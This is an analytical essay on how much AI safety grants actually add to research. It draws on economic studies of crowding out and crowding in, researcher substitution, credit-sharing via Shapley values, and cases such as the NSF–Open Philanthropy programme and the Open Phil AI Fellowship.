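Safety work that continues after the grant ends is the best sign of a lasting change of topic. The funder should wait a few years before checking for it, because papers from the original project will still be coming out, and should find out whether another safety grant has replaced the first. Stopping doesn't prove relabelling, since a professor can do three years of real safety research and then return to image classifiers.

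A professor who passes all these tests might still have changed direction without the grant, as rejected applicants did in Mancuso and Broström's Swedish study. The funder should therefore apply the same tests to the applicants it turned down.

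## What other funders do when one funder pays

Most professors who win an AI safety grant have other sources of money, which may give more or less in response. If another foundation gives a professor less because she now has enough, the grant has crowded out some of that foundation's money. If the foundation gives her more because the grant impressed its staff, the grant has crowded money in. Either reaction changes how much the grant adds to her research.

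### How a grant displaces or attracts other money

In the simplest form of crowding out, a funder withdraws because another has started paying. In 2004 the US government cut the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) reports that one of the government's reasons was that companies were paying for more university research. Many foundations do something similar on principle. Harvey Fineberg, retired president of the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, told Physics Today that philanthropies have always looked for subjects that nobody else pays for. A foundation that follows this rule strictly will leave a topic when another funder takes it up.

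The professor may also stop applying elsewhere. Proposals take weeks to write, and a group that can already pay its students has less reason to write another. This is hard to detect because the other funder has no record of an application it didn't receive. It is easier to see researchers apply more when they lose funding. Scott Delaney, who co-founded the tracking project Grant Witness, told The Wall Street Journal (2026) that American researchers had responded to federal cuts by submitting more applications.

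Her university can also move its own money. If a foundation pays for her postdoc, the department can give another group the money it had set aside for hers. American universities spend a lot of their own money on research, 46 cents per federal dollar in 2023, up from 38 cents roughly a decade earlier, according to *How the American Research University Survives* (Brown and Guile, 2026). But some of that goes to overhead that sponsors refuse to cover, and a university can't easily withdraw it.

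A grant can crowd in other funding by signaling quality. Payne (2001), in *Measuring the Effect of Federal Research Funding on Private Donations*, points out that government agencies pay for expert review of proposals, which private donors can rarely afford. Donors may therefore treat a federal award as evidence of quality that they couldn't get themselves.

A grant can also pay for the results a researcher needs to win the next one. Cynthia Friend, president of the Kavli Foundation, told Physics Today that researchers need "a proof of principle before their work is viable for federal funding". Timing helps to distinguish this effect from signaling, because an award can attract other funders as soon as it is public, whereas a pilot experiment has to succeed first. Pilot results are also more likely than a signal to be a real gain for the field, because they can show later funders that a project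 works.

### Estimates from American universities

Crowding in, where one funder's money attracts money from others, is easy to confuse with a department's success. When a department hires a star researcher, its federal grants, donations and company contracts may all rise without any of them causing the others. Economists try to separate crowding in from success with an instrument, something that changes a university's federal funding but has no other connection to the outcome they are studying.

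Payne used instruments of this kind to study donations to American universities, with data from before 2001. An extra dollar of federal research funding raised private donations by 65 cents at research universities. It lowered them by 9 cents at universities whose highest degree was a master's, and by 45 cents at liberal arts colleges. In Payne's account, federal money gives donors information but also replaces some of their donations, so donations rise or fall depending on which effect is larger. Some of the 65 cents may have been for scholarships or buildings rather than research.

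*Does Federal Research Funding Increase University Research Output?* (Payne and Siow, 2003) measures research output instead of donations. It uses the number of a university's alumni on the congressional committees that allocate federal spending as an instrument for the university's federal research funding. Across 68 research universities, an extra $1 million in federal funding (in 1996 dollars) led to 10 more articles and 0.2 more patents, with little change in citations per article. The estimate includes the effect of any other resources that rise or fall along with the federal money. If federal money had replaced other funding, the number of articles should hardly have changed.

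A $1.7 million NIH grant would produce about 17 extra papers at Payne and Siow's rate, far more than the roughly one that Jacob and Lefgren found. *Spending Wisely* (2010) notes the same disagreement among studies of research funding. Part of the gap is probably because Payne and Siow count papers by everyone at the university whom the money reached, while Jacob and Lefgren follow individual applicants, many of whom had other NIH grants.

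But Payne and Siow's figure may also be too high. *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, a study of academic chemistry, criticises the instrument they used on data from 1981–1998 for lacking statistical power. It also questions whether a seat on a committee affects grants that agencies award on merit.

Crowding in can turn into crowding out when funding becomes scarcer. *University R&D Funding Strategies in a Changing Federal Funding Environment* (Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood, 2014) examines biomedical research before and after the NIH's budget stopped growing quickly. While the budget doubled, from 1998 to 2003, each federal dollar brought in another 26 cents from non-federal sources. From 2006 onwards, the more research-intensive universities replaced federal money with non-federal money and kept their research spending stable. Less research-intensive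 institutions couldn't do this, and their total spending fell.

The strongest universities probably had more alternative sources of funding. *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities* estimates that philanthropy provides almost 30% of annual research funds at leading universities. If the same is true in AI safety, a professor at Stanford is more likely to replace a lost grant than an equally good professor at a little-known university. The professor at the little-known university may also benefit more from a grant's signal of quality to other funders. Blume-Kohout and colleagues found that successful federal applications still attracted non-federal money after 2006 at the less research-intensive institutions.

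*The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) provides the most detailed estimates, and the only ones that separate out computer science. It covers 3,460 academic fields, each roughly a department, at 266 American universities from 2010 to 2014. The study relates changes in each field's federal funding to changes in its other funding, using earlier funding levels as instrumental variables. A 1% increase in federal funding was associated with increases of 0.41% in nonprofit funding, 0.47% in industry funding and 0.22% in state and local funding.

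The effect is smaller in dollars than these percentages suggest, because federal money made up 63% of research funding and each of the other three sources only 5% to 6%. An extra federal dollar was associated with about 3 or 4 cents more from nonprofits, and roughly 10 cents more from all three sources together.

In mathematics and computer science overall, Lanahan and colleagues found no relationship between federal funding and other outside funding that was consistent across their models. But among the departments with the largest research budgets, a 1% rise in federal funding was associated with a rise of about 1.1% in nonprofit funding and 1.2% in industry funding. Those are the departments most AI safety funders know best. Lanahan and colleagues don't claim that federal funding caused these increases, and their main model failed one of the standard tests of its instruments. They also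 left out universities' own funds, so they couldn't tell whether universities moved that money elsewhere.

All these estimates measure how federal funding affects other funding, but an AI safety funder needs to know the reverse. A foundation's award is probably a weaker signal to the NSF than an NSF award is to a foundation, since the NSF has its own reviewers. The nearest evidence is a side result in Lanahan and colleagues' study, where nonprofit, industry and state funding also mostly rose together, but these relationships were about a tenth as strong as those with federal funding. So a foundation shouldn't assume that its grants bring in much other money.

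An estimate of counterfactual impact also shouldn't assume that other foundations will react quickly. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022) used American tax records from 2010 to 2019 to trace nearly one million grants to universities and research institutions. It found that 69% of funding relationships continued the next year, and the typical amount hardly changed even after seven years. If foundations had been watching each other closely and filling gaps, their giving should have shifted more.

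These relationships are between a foundation and a whole institution, however, so the data would not change if a foundation dropped one professor and funded another at the same university. This may explain why the data don't show the problem described by Mark Raizen, a physicist with mostly philanthropic funding, who complained to Physics Today that foundations stop paying once an idea has been shown to work.

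Foundations tend to support the same recipients. Two funders with one recipient in common were 135 times as likely to share another as two funders picked at random. They may follow each other's signals or just like the same universities.

### When federal money disappears

If funders readily replace one another, a researcher who loses money from one should recover most of it from others. Babina and colleagues tested this with grant records from 2001 to 2017 at 22 American universities. They compared researchers whose narrow research area temporarily lost at least 40% of its total federal funding with researchers whose area had no such cut.

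Researchers' total funding fell by 14%, less than their federal funding did. Private funding rose by 29% in fields that receive any, so companies replaced part of the loss. But affected researchers published about 15% fewer papers, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and more highly cited. The researchers' chance of appearing on a patent roughly doubled, and companies owned more of the patents. An AI safety professor who loses a foundation grant might likewise keep her group going on company money but do different research.

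The federal cuts of 2025 were a much larger shock. The NIH terminated 2,291 active grants and withdrew $2.45 billion (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups*). The terminations ran from February to mid-August, and researchers had already spent about 52% of the grant money (Higher Ed Dive, 2026, reporting on the same study). The NIH froze another 1,534 grants.

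Several foundations stepped in after the NIH withdrew funding. The Moore Foundation set aside $55 million for about 400 postdocs, from a 2025 science budget of more than $210 million. The Simons Foundation offered $45 million to help institutions in New York State hire 55 junior professors, and added nearly $34 million to two other programmes. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement gave $800,000 to 11 of its awardees who had lost federal money or were still waiting for it. Together, these sums come to about $135 million, or between 5% and 6% of what the NIH withdrew.

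That percentage only roughly measures how much foundations replaced. It leaves out universities' own emergency funds and foundations whose response Physics Today didn't cover or put a figure on. It also includes money that could not have replaced an NIH grant, since much of the Simons funding was for mathematics and physics. The foundations may also have taken some of the money from other work they would have supported.

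The foundations' response was small partly because they chose to do other things. Michele Hujber, summarising figures from the Science Philanthropy Alliance, puts nonprofits' current giving to American research at $16.8 billion in 2023. Covering the whole NIH loss would have taken about 15% of one year's giving, which would have been painful but possible. But Fineberg thinks philanthropies can "fill gaps, not gulfs", and the NIH was not the only agency in trouble.

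Foundations also had reason to wait, because the courts might restore the funding. By August 2026, Grant Witness estimated that nearly 5,800 NIH grants had been terminated, frozen or otherwise disrupted since March 2025, and that court orders and settlements had helped restore about 4,550 of them. By then universities had laid off staff and cancelled projects, so replacement money that arrives a year late may not save the research.

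Early-career researchers were disproportionately affected and were more likely to depend on a single grant. The Moore and Simons programmes supported much the same group, which suggests that foundations look for people with few alternatives when they fill gaps. This also supports the idea that a grant to a postdoc with no other funding is more likely to be additional than a grant to a professor who has four.

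The events of 2025 understate the chance of replacing a single AI safety grant. If a foundation turns down one professor, every other funder still has its full budget, so she has a better chance of replacing the money than the thousands of NIH grantees who were all looking for funding at once. She may also have a better chance of getting federal funding than most scientists. Andrew Feig of the Research Corporation for Science Advancement lists AI among the few subjects the current administration favours.

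The 2025 cuts are a better guide to what would happen if Coefficient Giving left AI safety altogether. It gave about $400 million in 2025, while all the other funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gave roughly $154 million. To replace its funding, the others would have had to give about 3.6 times what they did.

### A field with a few well-informed funders

AI safety funders often support the same organisations, and many of their staff know one another. A funder considering a $300,000 project can often ask the others whether they plan to fund it. Displacement can therefore happen faster than in American science as a whole, where thousands of foundations give to universities and few could follow what the rest are doing.

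If two foundations like the same project and each expects the other to pay for it, both may turn it down to save money for something else. Each would have reason to think its own grant was probably unnecessary, but the project would get nothing. They can avoid this by talking before they decide, but only if they are frank about how much they want the project funded.

One funder's decision can also influence another's. If Coefficient Giving turns a professor down, a smaller funder may take this as a bad sign and turn her down as well. She then loses two grants because of the first rejection. A study that compared her with successful applicants would overstate the first grant's effect on the field, because the smaller funder would spend its money on another safety project. Awards from three funders may also be weaker evidence of a project's quality than they seem, if all three relied on the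 same adviser.

Some funders deal with these problems by pooling their money. This makes the coordination visible, but not what each partner would have done alone.

### The NSF and Open Philanthropy

The NSF published its call for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* in February 2023, together with Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. Applications were due in May 2023 and January 2024. Open Philanthropy gave the NSF $5 million of the planned $20 million to pass on to research projects. The NSF later announced $10.9 million for research under the programme.

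Whether Open Philanthropy's $5 million attracted $15 million of public money depends on what the NSF would have done alone. The table assumes that the NSF's total budget was fixed and that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have kept its $5 million.

| What the NSF would have done alone | Change in safety research | Change in the NSF's other research |
|---|---|---|
| Spent $20M on the programme | None | +$5M |
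| Spent $15M on the programme | +$5M | None |
| Not run the programme | +$20M | −$15M |

Total research funding rises by $5 million in every row because, under these assumptions, the partnership can change how much of the NSF's money goes to safety but not how much money the NSF has. In the third row, an AI safety funder would see a gain of $20 million in safety research, while someone who thinks all computer science is equally valuable would see a gain of $5 million.

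The public record doesn't show which row is right. Both partners appear on the original call, so Open Philanthropy had joined before anyone applied. The NSF has since archived the call, which could mean the programme depended on outside money. But agencies often close programmes after a couple of rounds, and safety research can continue under broader calls.

NSF planning documents from before the partnership would be much better evidence. An early budget with $15 million for safe learning systems would support the second row, and a record showing that staff failed to get the idea approved until a partner appeared would support the third. Without them, an evaluator could check whether safety's share of computing awards rose more at NSF in 2023 and 2024 than at comparable agencies with no philanthropic partner. That would still be weak evidence, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and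 interest in AI safety was rising everywhere.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project raised its money in two stages, which makes it slightly easier to study. Nine partners, including Schmidt Sciences and Amazon Web Services, backed the original fund of just over £15 million in July 2025. In its announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government invited other governments, philanthropists and companies to join. Six more, including OpenAI and the Australian government's AI safety institute, had joined by February 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute announced another £12 million.

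The order of events suggests that the later money funded additional projects. Applications closed in September 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute planned to decide by 19 November, three months before it announced the new partners. OpenAI says its £5.6 million didn't affect how the institute chose projects, and only increased the number of approved projects the fund could support. The 60 awards average £450,000, so £15 million would have paid for about 33 of them, and OpenAI's contribution for about 12.

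The institute could check this if it kept a ranked list of the shortlisted proposals. The projects that ranked too low to be funded with £15 million but high enough to be funded with £27 million are the ones the new partners added. This method would fail if the later partners had already promised their money privately in November, or if the British government would have made up the difference. Some of those projects might also have found other funders.

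It is harder to tell whether the first partners drew in the later ones. Six organisations accepted a public invitation, which is consistent with crowding in. But they may have joined because of the British government, the advisory board or the quality of the applications, rather than because Schmidt Sciences had contributed. To claim the credit, a philanthropic partner would need evidence that it influenced a later one, such as a pledge that depended on its own contribution or minutes in which the later partner discussed its involvement.

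The source of the later money also matters. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund exists to pay for AI safety work, so its share would probably have gone to the field anyway. Australian government money is more likely to be new to AI safety. OpenAI's money could be either, depending on whether it came out of a budget for outside alignment research. An evaluator would need to know each partner's spending on AI safety before and after it joined, but the announcements give figures only for OpenAI's contribution and Amazon's offer of up to £5 million in computing credits.

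The doubt over a second round is weak evidence against lasting crowding in, because a coalition that had attracted permanent new funding would probably want to spend it on another round. But the UK AI Security Institute still expects to run other academic grant programmes, so the money may continue through those.

### Sharing the credit

Important research often has several funders. *Funding CRISPR* (Fajardo-Ortiz, Hornbostel and colleagues, 2022) examined who paid for research on CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, using papers published up to early 2022. The main US government agencies supported both the underlying biology and the technology, while philanthropies, apart from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, tended to concentrate on the technology. The technology depended on discoveries in the biology, so funders of either can say they made it possible. But funding acknowledgements don't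 show whether the technology would have been developed without a particular funder.

Suppose two foundations support a project worth 100. If the project needs both, each has a counterfactual impact of 100, because the project would fail if either withdrew. If either could have paid for it alone, each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Their impacts add up to 200 in the first case and zero in the second, although the project is worth 100 in both.

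The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides the credit so that it always adds up. Imagine the funders joining one at a time, and give each one whatever the project's value rises by when it joins. Then average over every possible order:

Shapley value of a funder = average over all orders of (value just after it joins − value just before)

If the project needs both foundations, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 100. If either one is enough, the first adds 100 and the second adds nothing. Each foundation joins first in half of the orders, so it gets 50 in both cases.

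| The project (worth 100) | Counterfactual impact of each funder | Shapley value of each funder |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both funders | 100 | 50 |
| Needs only one of them | 0 | 50 |

The best argument for the Shapley value is that funders who each rely on counterfactual impact can together spend more than a project is worth. Suppose the project is worth 100, needs both foundations, and costs each of them 60 in the same units. Each foundation compares its cost of 60 with a counterfactual impact of 100 and pays, so together they spend 120 on something worth 100. With the Shapley value, each compares 60 with 50 and refuses, which is the right decision for the group.

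The objection is that a funder should care about what its own money changes, and the Shapley value can misstate this. If a project worth 100 needs 60 from each of two foundations, and the first has already spent its 60 and can't get it back, the second should pay because its 60 secures the full 100. Its Shapley value is only 50, which makes paying look like a loss. The opposite error occurs when either foundation could fund the project alone for 40. Once one has paid, another 40 achieves nothing, but a Shapley value of 50 makes it look worthwhile.

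The objection is right that, once the other funders' choices are fixed, a foundation should base its decision on its marginal effect, the difference its own money makes, including the value of any money it frees. The bad deal arises because each foundation treats the other's contribution as certain before either has paid. They can avoid it without the Shapley value by comparing the project's total value with its total cost before anyone commits. AI safety has few enough major funders for this to be practical. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing the cost afterwards, or for annual reports in which several foundations would otherwise each claim full credit for the same project.

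Even for those purposes, the answer depends on who counts as a contributor. Suppose either foundation could fund a project alone, but the project also needs one particular professor. If she is included, her Shapley value is about 67 and each foundation's falls from 50 to about 17. Funders usually leave out the researchers, which makes their own shares look larger.

The Shapley value also requires more counterfactual estimates. The Alignment Project has sixteen backers, so a full calculation would need a value for each of the 65,536 possible combinations of funders.

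The NSF programme has only two funders, but calculating Open Philanthropy's Shapley value still requires knowing what the NSF would have done without it. Suppose Open Philanthropy could have funded $5 million of safety research by itself. If the NSF would have spent its $15 million on safety anyway, Open Philanthropy's Shapley value is $5 million of the $20 million. If the NSF would have spent nothing on safety without Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy adds $5 million when it joins first and $20 million when it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, $12.5 million.

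## What researchers would have done without the grant

A grant can bring new money into a field and still add little research, because researchers were already busy. If a professor starts spending five hours a week on a safety project, those hours come from her other projects, her teaching, her grant applications or her evenings. Researcher substitution occurs when a grant moves people or hours from other work instead of adding to the total. It can happen within one professor's week, when a group recruits a student, or across the whole research workforce.

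### A professor's hours

*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) uses a survey of 4,003 professors at about 150 large American research institutions. On average, the professors expected to work 48.6 hours a week over the next five years, with 18.5 hours spent on research, 4.5 on fundraising, 7.5 on administration, and about 18 on teaching and other work. Professors in engineering and mathematics, the group that probably includes computer science, expected to spend 6.1 hours on fundraising.

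A grant that replaces fundraising could therefore free several hours a week. To estimate the effect, Bertolotti and colleagues built a model in which each professor has a fixed load of teaching and administration, and chooses how long to spend on research and on fundraising. The two main equations are:

total funding = minimum funding + guaranteed funding + (money raised per hour × fundraising hours)

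research output = α × (total funding)^γ × (research hours)^(1 − γ)

Here α is the professor's productivity, and γ is how much her output depends on money relative to time. Professors in the model value their salary and their research, and dislike long hours. More guaranteed funding makes an hour of fundraising less worthwhile and an hour of research more productive, so they shift their time towards research.

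To estimate α and γ, Bertolotti and colleagues asked each professor how much salary she would give up to get an extra $250,000 or $1 million of guaranteed research funding over five years, or to have no administrative duties. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for each dollar of research funding, and $68 to avoid an hour of administrative work.

In the model, research time rises by about 25% in total if guaranteed funding roughly triples for every professor, a far bigger change than one ordinary grant. The figure comes from a simulation based on answers to hypothetical questions, and nobody observed what these professors did after receiving more money. Only about 3% of the professors invited completed the survey, though their publications and grants looked much like those of the professors who didn't.

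Spending less time on fundraising can't account for all of the extra time. A 25% increase on 18.5 hours is about 4.6 hours, slightly more than the average professor spends on fundraising, and professors in the model still raise some money. Because the model holds teaching and administration fixed, part of the gain must come from longer working weeks.

Much of the extra money also replaces funding that professors would otherwise have raised elsewhere. Guaranteed funding averaged about $52,000 a year, so tripling it adds roughly $108,000, but total budgets grow by only about $60,000, or 41%. In the model, this crowding out cancels a little under half of the increase.

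An ordinary AI safety grant would probably free up less of a professor's time than guaranteed funding. She has to apply for it, and applying takes up some of the fundraising time it would save. She also has to spend it on one topic, whereas professors in the model can spend guaranteed funding on anything. Bertolotti and colleagues treat research output as a single quantity, so they can't tell whether hours on safety would replace hours on something else. If a grant requires five hours a week of safety research and saves one hour of fundraising, the professor has to take the other four from her existing work or her free time.

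The model gives little support for buying research hours through teaching relief. When Bertolotti and colleagues redistributed only teaching and administrative duties among professors in the same broad field, total output rose by about 1%, compared with about 150% when they redistributed only funding, a figure they regard as an upper bound. Their test moved duties between professors without reducing the total, so it isn't a direct test of teaching relief. Still, a funder that pays for a replacement lecturer should check that the professor spent the freed time on research.

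### Where students and postdocs come from

Professors who are short of time usually hire a student or postdoc. This adds research hours to the group, but the new hire would nearly always have been doing something else, such as studying another topic, working in another laboratory or taking a job in industry.

A funder's gain from a grant depends heavily on what the researcher would have done without it. Suppose a funder that cares only about AI safety values a student's safety research at 10, other safety research the student might have done at 8, and unrelated research at 0. Capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, could have a negative value for this funder, say −3, because it may bring dangerous systems closer.

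| What the student would have done | Value of that work | Gain if nobody takes the student's place | Gain if an equally good person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | −3 | 13 | 10 |
| Other safety research | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Unrelated research | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last column assumes that the replacement comes from unrelated research. If the replacement comes from a third safety group, that group bears the loss instead.

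Replacement is probably easiest in capabilities research, since a leading AI company that loses one good applicant can usually hire another. Keeping someone out of such a job may therefore avoid less harm than the first row suggests. A small safety group with an unusual specialism could struggle to fill a vacancy, so hiring its postdoc may gain the field very little. (Someone who thinks capabilities research is good for the world would put a positive number in the first row and get a smaller gain.)

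Job titles don't reliably indicate these values. A job at an AI company may be on a safety team, in which case the grant has moved a safety researcher from industry to academia. Grants most clearly add research hours when they fund people who would otherwise have left research, which may be why NIH postdoctoral fellowships had a larger relative effect on output than research grants.

Knowing where people went after a programme doesn't show what the programme changed. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of AI safety fellowships, found that 80% now work in AI safety. The count was quick and relied on AI tools and a subjective judgement about which jobs qualify. Even if the figure is right, some alumni might have entered the field without a fellowship, since many applicants already want a career in it. If 65% would have done so, the fellowships account for 15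 of the 80 percentage points.

### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran a fellowship for doctoral students in machine learning that shows how hard it is to judge what researchers would have done without a grant. The numbers below come from the funder's pages, except those for 2018, which are from Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018). Each class's total covers up to five years of support.

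| Class | Fellows | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1.1M |
| 2019 | 8 | $2.3M |
| 2020 | 10 | $2.3M |
| 2021 | 4 or 5 | $1.0M or $1.3M |
| 2022 | 11 | $1.8M |

The sources disagree about the size of the 2021 fellowship. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) gives four fellows and $1.0 million but profiles five people. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) gives five fellows and $1.3 million, so five is probably correct.

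Open Philanthropy chose its 2019 class of AI fellows from more than 175 applicants (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2019) and its 2021 class from 397. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021), an October 2021 call for applications, offered a stipend of $40,000 a year, tuition and fees, and $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research costs. Students who already had funding were welcome to apply.

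Most people who could win the fellowship would probably have done a doctorate anyway. Many were already enrolled at universities such as Berkeley, MIT and Stanford. One member of the 2019 class had already received a fellowship from Microsoft, and one member of the 2022 class was in the fifth year of a doctorate. The fellowship therefore probably created few extra doctorates. It did free money that a supervisor or department would have spent on the fellow, which they could then spend on another student working on any topic.

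The programme was meant to let fellows work out for themselves which research was most valuable and to build a community of people who cared about AI's long-term effects. Producing more safety papers was not its direct aim. Open Philanthropy suggested topics to applicants that centred on alignment, but encouraged other ideas. In a forum comment, a member of the funder's technical AI staff rejected a description of the fellows as early-career AI safety researchers, saying that most were not.

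Behavioural additionality is a better test of a programme like this than a count of papers. The fellowship could have had an impact if it led students to take AI risk more seriously, to start working on it sooner, or to choose projects that their supervisors' grants would not have covered. But the funder selected people partly for their interest in AI's long-term effects, so many of them might have moved into this work without the fellowship.

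The possible gain also varied between fellows. In the 2019 class, one student was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, while another studied how AI systems could learn what people want when people behave irrationally. Moving the first student into safety research would have been a large change. The second was already doing research that many safety funders would want to support, so the fellowship had less to change.

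Five of the eleven fellows in the 2022 class had also won a Vitalik Buterin fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy and the institute split the costs of those five equally. The institute had chosen these students and might well have paid the full amount otherwise. If so, Open Philanthropy's half mainly freed up the institute's money, which probably went to similar work.

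The two fellowships also had different rules about other funding. Open Philanthropy welcomed students who had it, whereas the Future of Life Institute accepts existing doctoral students only if they "would not otherwise have funding" for research on existential safety. The second rule targets additionality more directly, but a supervisor who wants to save money can make a student eligible by declining to fund them.

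The Open Phil AI Fellowship seems to have ended with its 2022 class, since Open Philanthropy's grants list, as of July 2025, showed no later one. The Future of Life Institute took no applications for its Buterin fellowship in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered its direction.

### When researchers are scarce

Researchers can move between topics fairly quickly, but training new ones takes years. Goolsbee (1998) argued in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that this makes public research spending less effective than it looks. Most of the spending goes to salaries. When the government spends more, employers compete for much the same people, and part of the money becomes higher pay for work that would have happened anyway. Firms that get no government money also have to pay their scientists more, so they do less research.

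A simple formula shows how this works. Let ε be the percentage increase in the number of researchers when pay rises by 1%. For a small increase in total salary spending, the share that pays for extra researchers is

ε ÷ (1 + ε)

If ε is 0.5, a third of the new money adds researchers, and if ε is 4, four fifths does. The rest raises pay.

Goolsbee found that US government spending on research raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for those in defence-related fields, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's account of his results, reports that mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not. This pattern supports Goolsbee's explanation, because a general rise in engineers' pay would have helped both groups.

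Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effects of research spending may be 30% to 50% too high. If so, about a quarter to a third of the apparent increase in research is higher pay for researchers.

Later evidence suggests a similar but smaller effect. *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited* (2008), which examined business research subsidies in a panel of OECD countries, found that they increased companies' research spending by roughly 20% more than research employment. For example, spending might rise by 12% while the number of research staff rises by 10%. If higher pay explains the whole gap, it absorbed about a sixth of the extra spending, and most of the money still paid for more staff. *Who writes the pay slip?*, a study of subsidies in Flanders, points out that a bigger budget can also go into duplicate or riskier research.

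Goolsbee's argument is about science as a whole, but AI safety is a small part of a large labour market. A funder that wants a few hundred more safety researchers could draw them from other areas of machine learning without raising pay across the field. Experienced people who can supervise a safety group are much scarcer. Several funders now want to hire or support them, so extra money is more likely to raise their pay. Universities with fixed pay scales may then lose them to nonprofits and companies.

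If researchers readily leave neighbouring fields for AI safety, less of the grant money merely raises pay, but those fields lose each researcher who moves.

Training more people could ease the shortage. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, criticised governments for subsidising the demand for scientists without asking whether the supply could respond. In AI safety, a project grant mostly adds to demand, because the professor uses it to hire. A fellowship adds to supply only if it brings someone into research or keeps them there. The Open Phil AI Fellowship probably did this for few of its winners.

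### Safety research that happens anyway

The cost of drawing someone into AI safety also depends on how useful their previous research was for safety. The rough estimate that academics in neighbouring fields contribute about as much to AI safety as the effective altruism movement comes from an online forum, where people have argued about it since around 2020. It started from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. It then estimated the share of their work that is relevant to safety:

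relevant share = (C × O × L) + (S × L)

C is the share of AI research aimed at capabilities, and O is the part of that research that also helps with the safety of current systems. S is the share aimed directly at the safety of current systems. L is the part of such safety research that would also help with much more advanced AI. The final step was to count each unit of this research as 80% less effective than research aimed directly at the risks of advanced AI.

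If 2% of 100,000 academics counted as relevant (the 2% is an invented figure), that would be 2,000 people, or the equivalent of 400 dedicated safety researchers after an 80% discount. The person who made the estimate was confident that academia contributes a notable amount, but had little confidence in the particular numbers.

Much of the disagreement was about the discount. One safety researcher replied that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people with other aims rarely help with its core problems. He thought the effective altruism movement did about 70% of the valuable work, which would imply a discount well above 80%. Another commenter was unsure whether ignorance of the larger risks makes a researcher's work 10% or 98% less useful. In the example above, the answer would be 1,800 researchers with a 10% discount and 40 with a 98% discount.

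Other replies questioned what a total can show, since some problems in AI safety complement each other. Plenty of robustness research may not make up for a lack of alignment research if both are necessary. A commenter who was deploying AI in hospitals argued that much of the safety work donors support isn't neglected at all, because companies have strong commercial reasons to make their systems robust.

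The size of the discount determines how much a funder gains from a grant that leads someone to switch. Suppose a professor moves from ordinary robustness research to dedicated safety research worth 1. With an 80% discount, her old work was worth 0.2 and the gain is 0.8. With a 10% discount, her old work was worth 0.9 and the gain is 0.1. People who think ordinary academic research does little for safety therefore have the most reason to pay academics to switch.

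The data behind this debate are old. An annual review for 2019 contained about 50 paper-length pieces of safety research from the effective altruism community. By 2026, one review had covered 210 safety benchmarks, and the Alignment Project had received more than 800 applications. These counts measure different things, and dedicated funding produced some of the growth, so they don't show how much safety research now happens without that funding. But if academic interest has also grown for other reasons, a professor is more likely to do safety research without a grant than she was in 2020, and the average grant adds less.

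### When AI systems do part of the research

AI agents that write code and run experiments let a professor buy research without hiring anyone. Money can then buy some of what only her hours could do before, so γ in the model of professors' time should rise. Doubling a professor's funding while her research hours stay the same multiplies her output by 2^γ, a gain of about 15% if γ is 0.2 and about 52% if γ is 0.6. Roughly four fifths of the surveyed professors fell between these values. A higher γ would let a safety grant add more research while taking fewer people from other work.

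Schmidt Sciences and Thinking Machines Lab already support research in this way. But computing can also be scarce. If the supply of chips can't keep up with demand, some of the extra money will go toward higher chip prices, just as some went toward higher pay for engineers in Goolsbee's study.

People still have to choose the questions, check the results and decide what to fund. Coefficient Giving is already short of grantmakers, who, like researchers, have to judge which safety research is worth doing.

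Cheaper research could also reduce the counterfactual impact of grants. Suppose a safety project once needed a postdoc for a year at a cost of $150,000, and a professor can now do it with $10,000 of computing and a few weeks of her own time. Without a grant, she would probably have dropped the more expensive version, but she may be able to pay for the cheaper one from her existing budget.

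## What a study of AI safety grants could detect

No published study seems to compare professors who won AI safety grants with professors who applied and were rejected. The closest thing to a review of the evidence is *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), which audited 17 training programmes, mostly short fellowships and courses for people entering the field. None had published a comparison group or followed up its rejected applicants, and only two reported a survey response rate. Every programme that mentioned counterfactual impact relied on participants' own opinions of it.

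Funders may know more than they publish. In a comment on the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS, one of the 17 programmes, wrote that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never shared the results. He didn't say whether the investigations had a comparison group.

### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

The Future of Life Institute ran an early grant programme for AI safety research, and it kept a record of what its grantees produced. As Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, reported, about 300 teams applied for a total of about $100 million, and reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals. That July the institute chose 37 teams to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. (The institute's later page on the programme gives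 $6.5 million.)

About a year and a half later, the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) counted 43 peer-reviewed papers by grantees, slightly more than one per team, and 87 workshops they had organised or attended. Most teams had received only their first instalment by then, so the final number of papers was probably higher.

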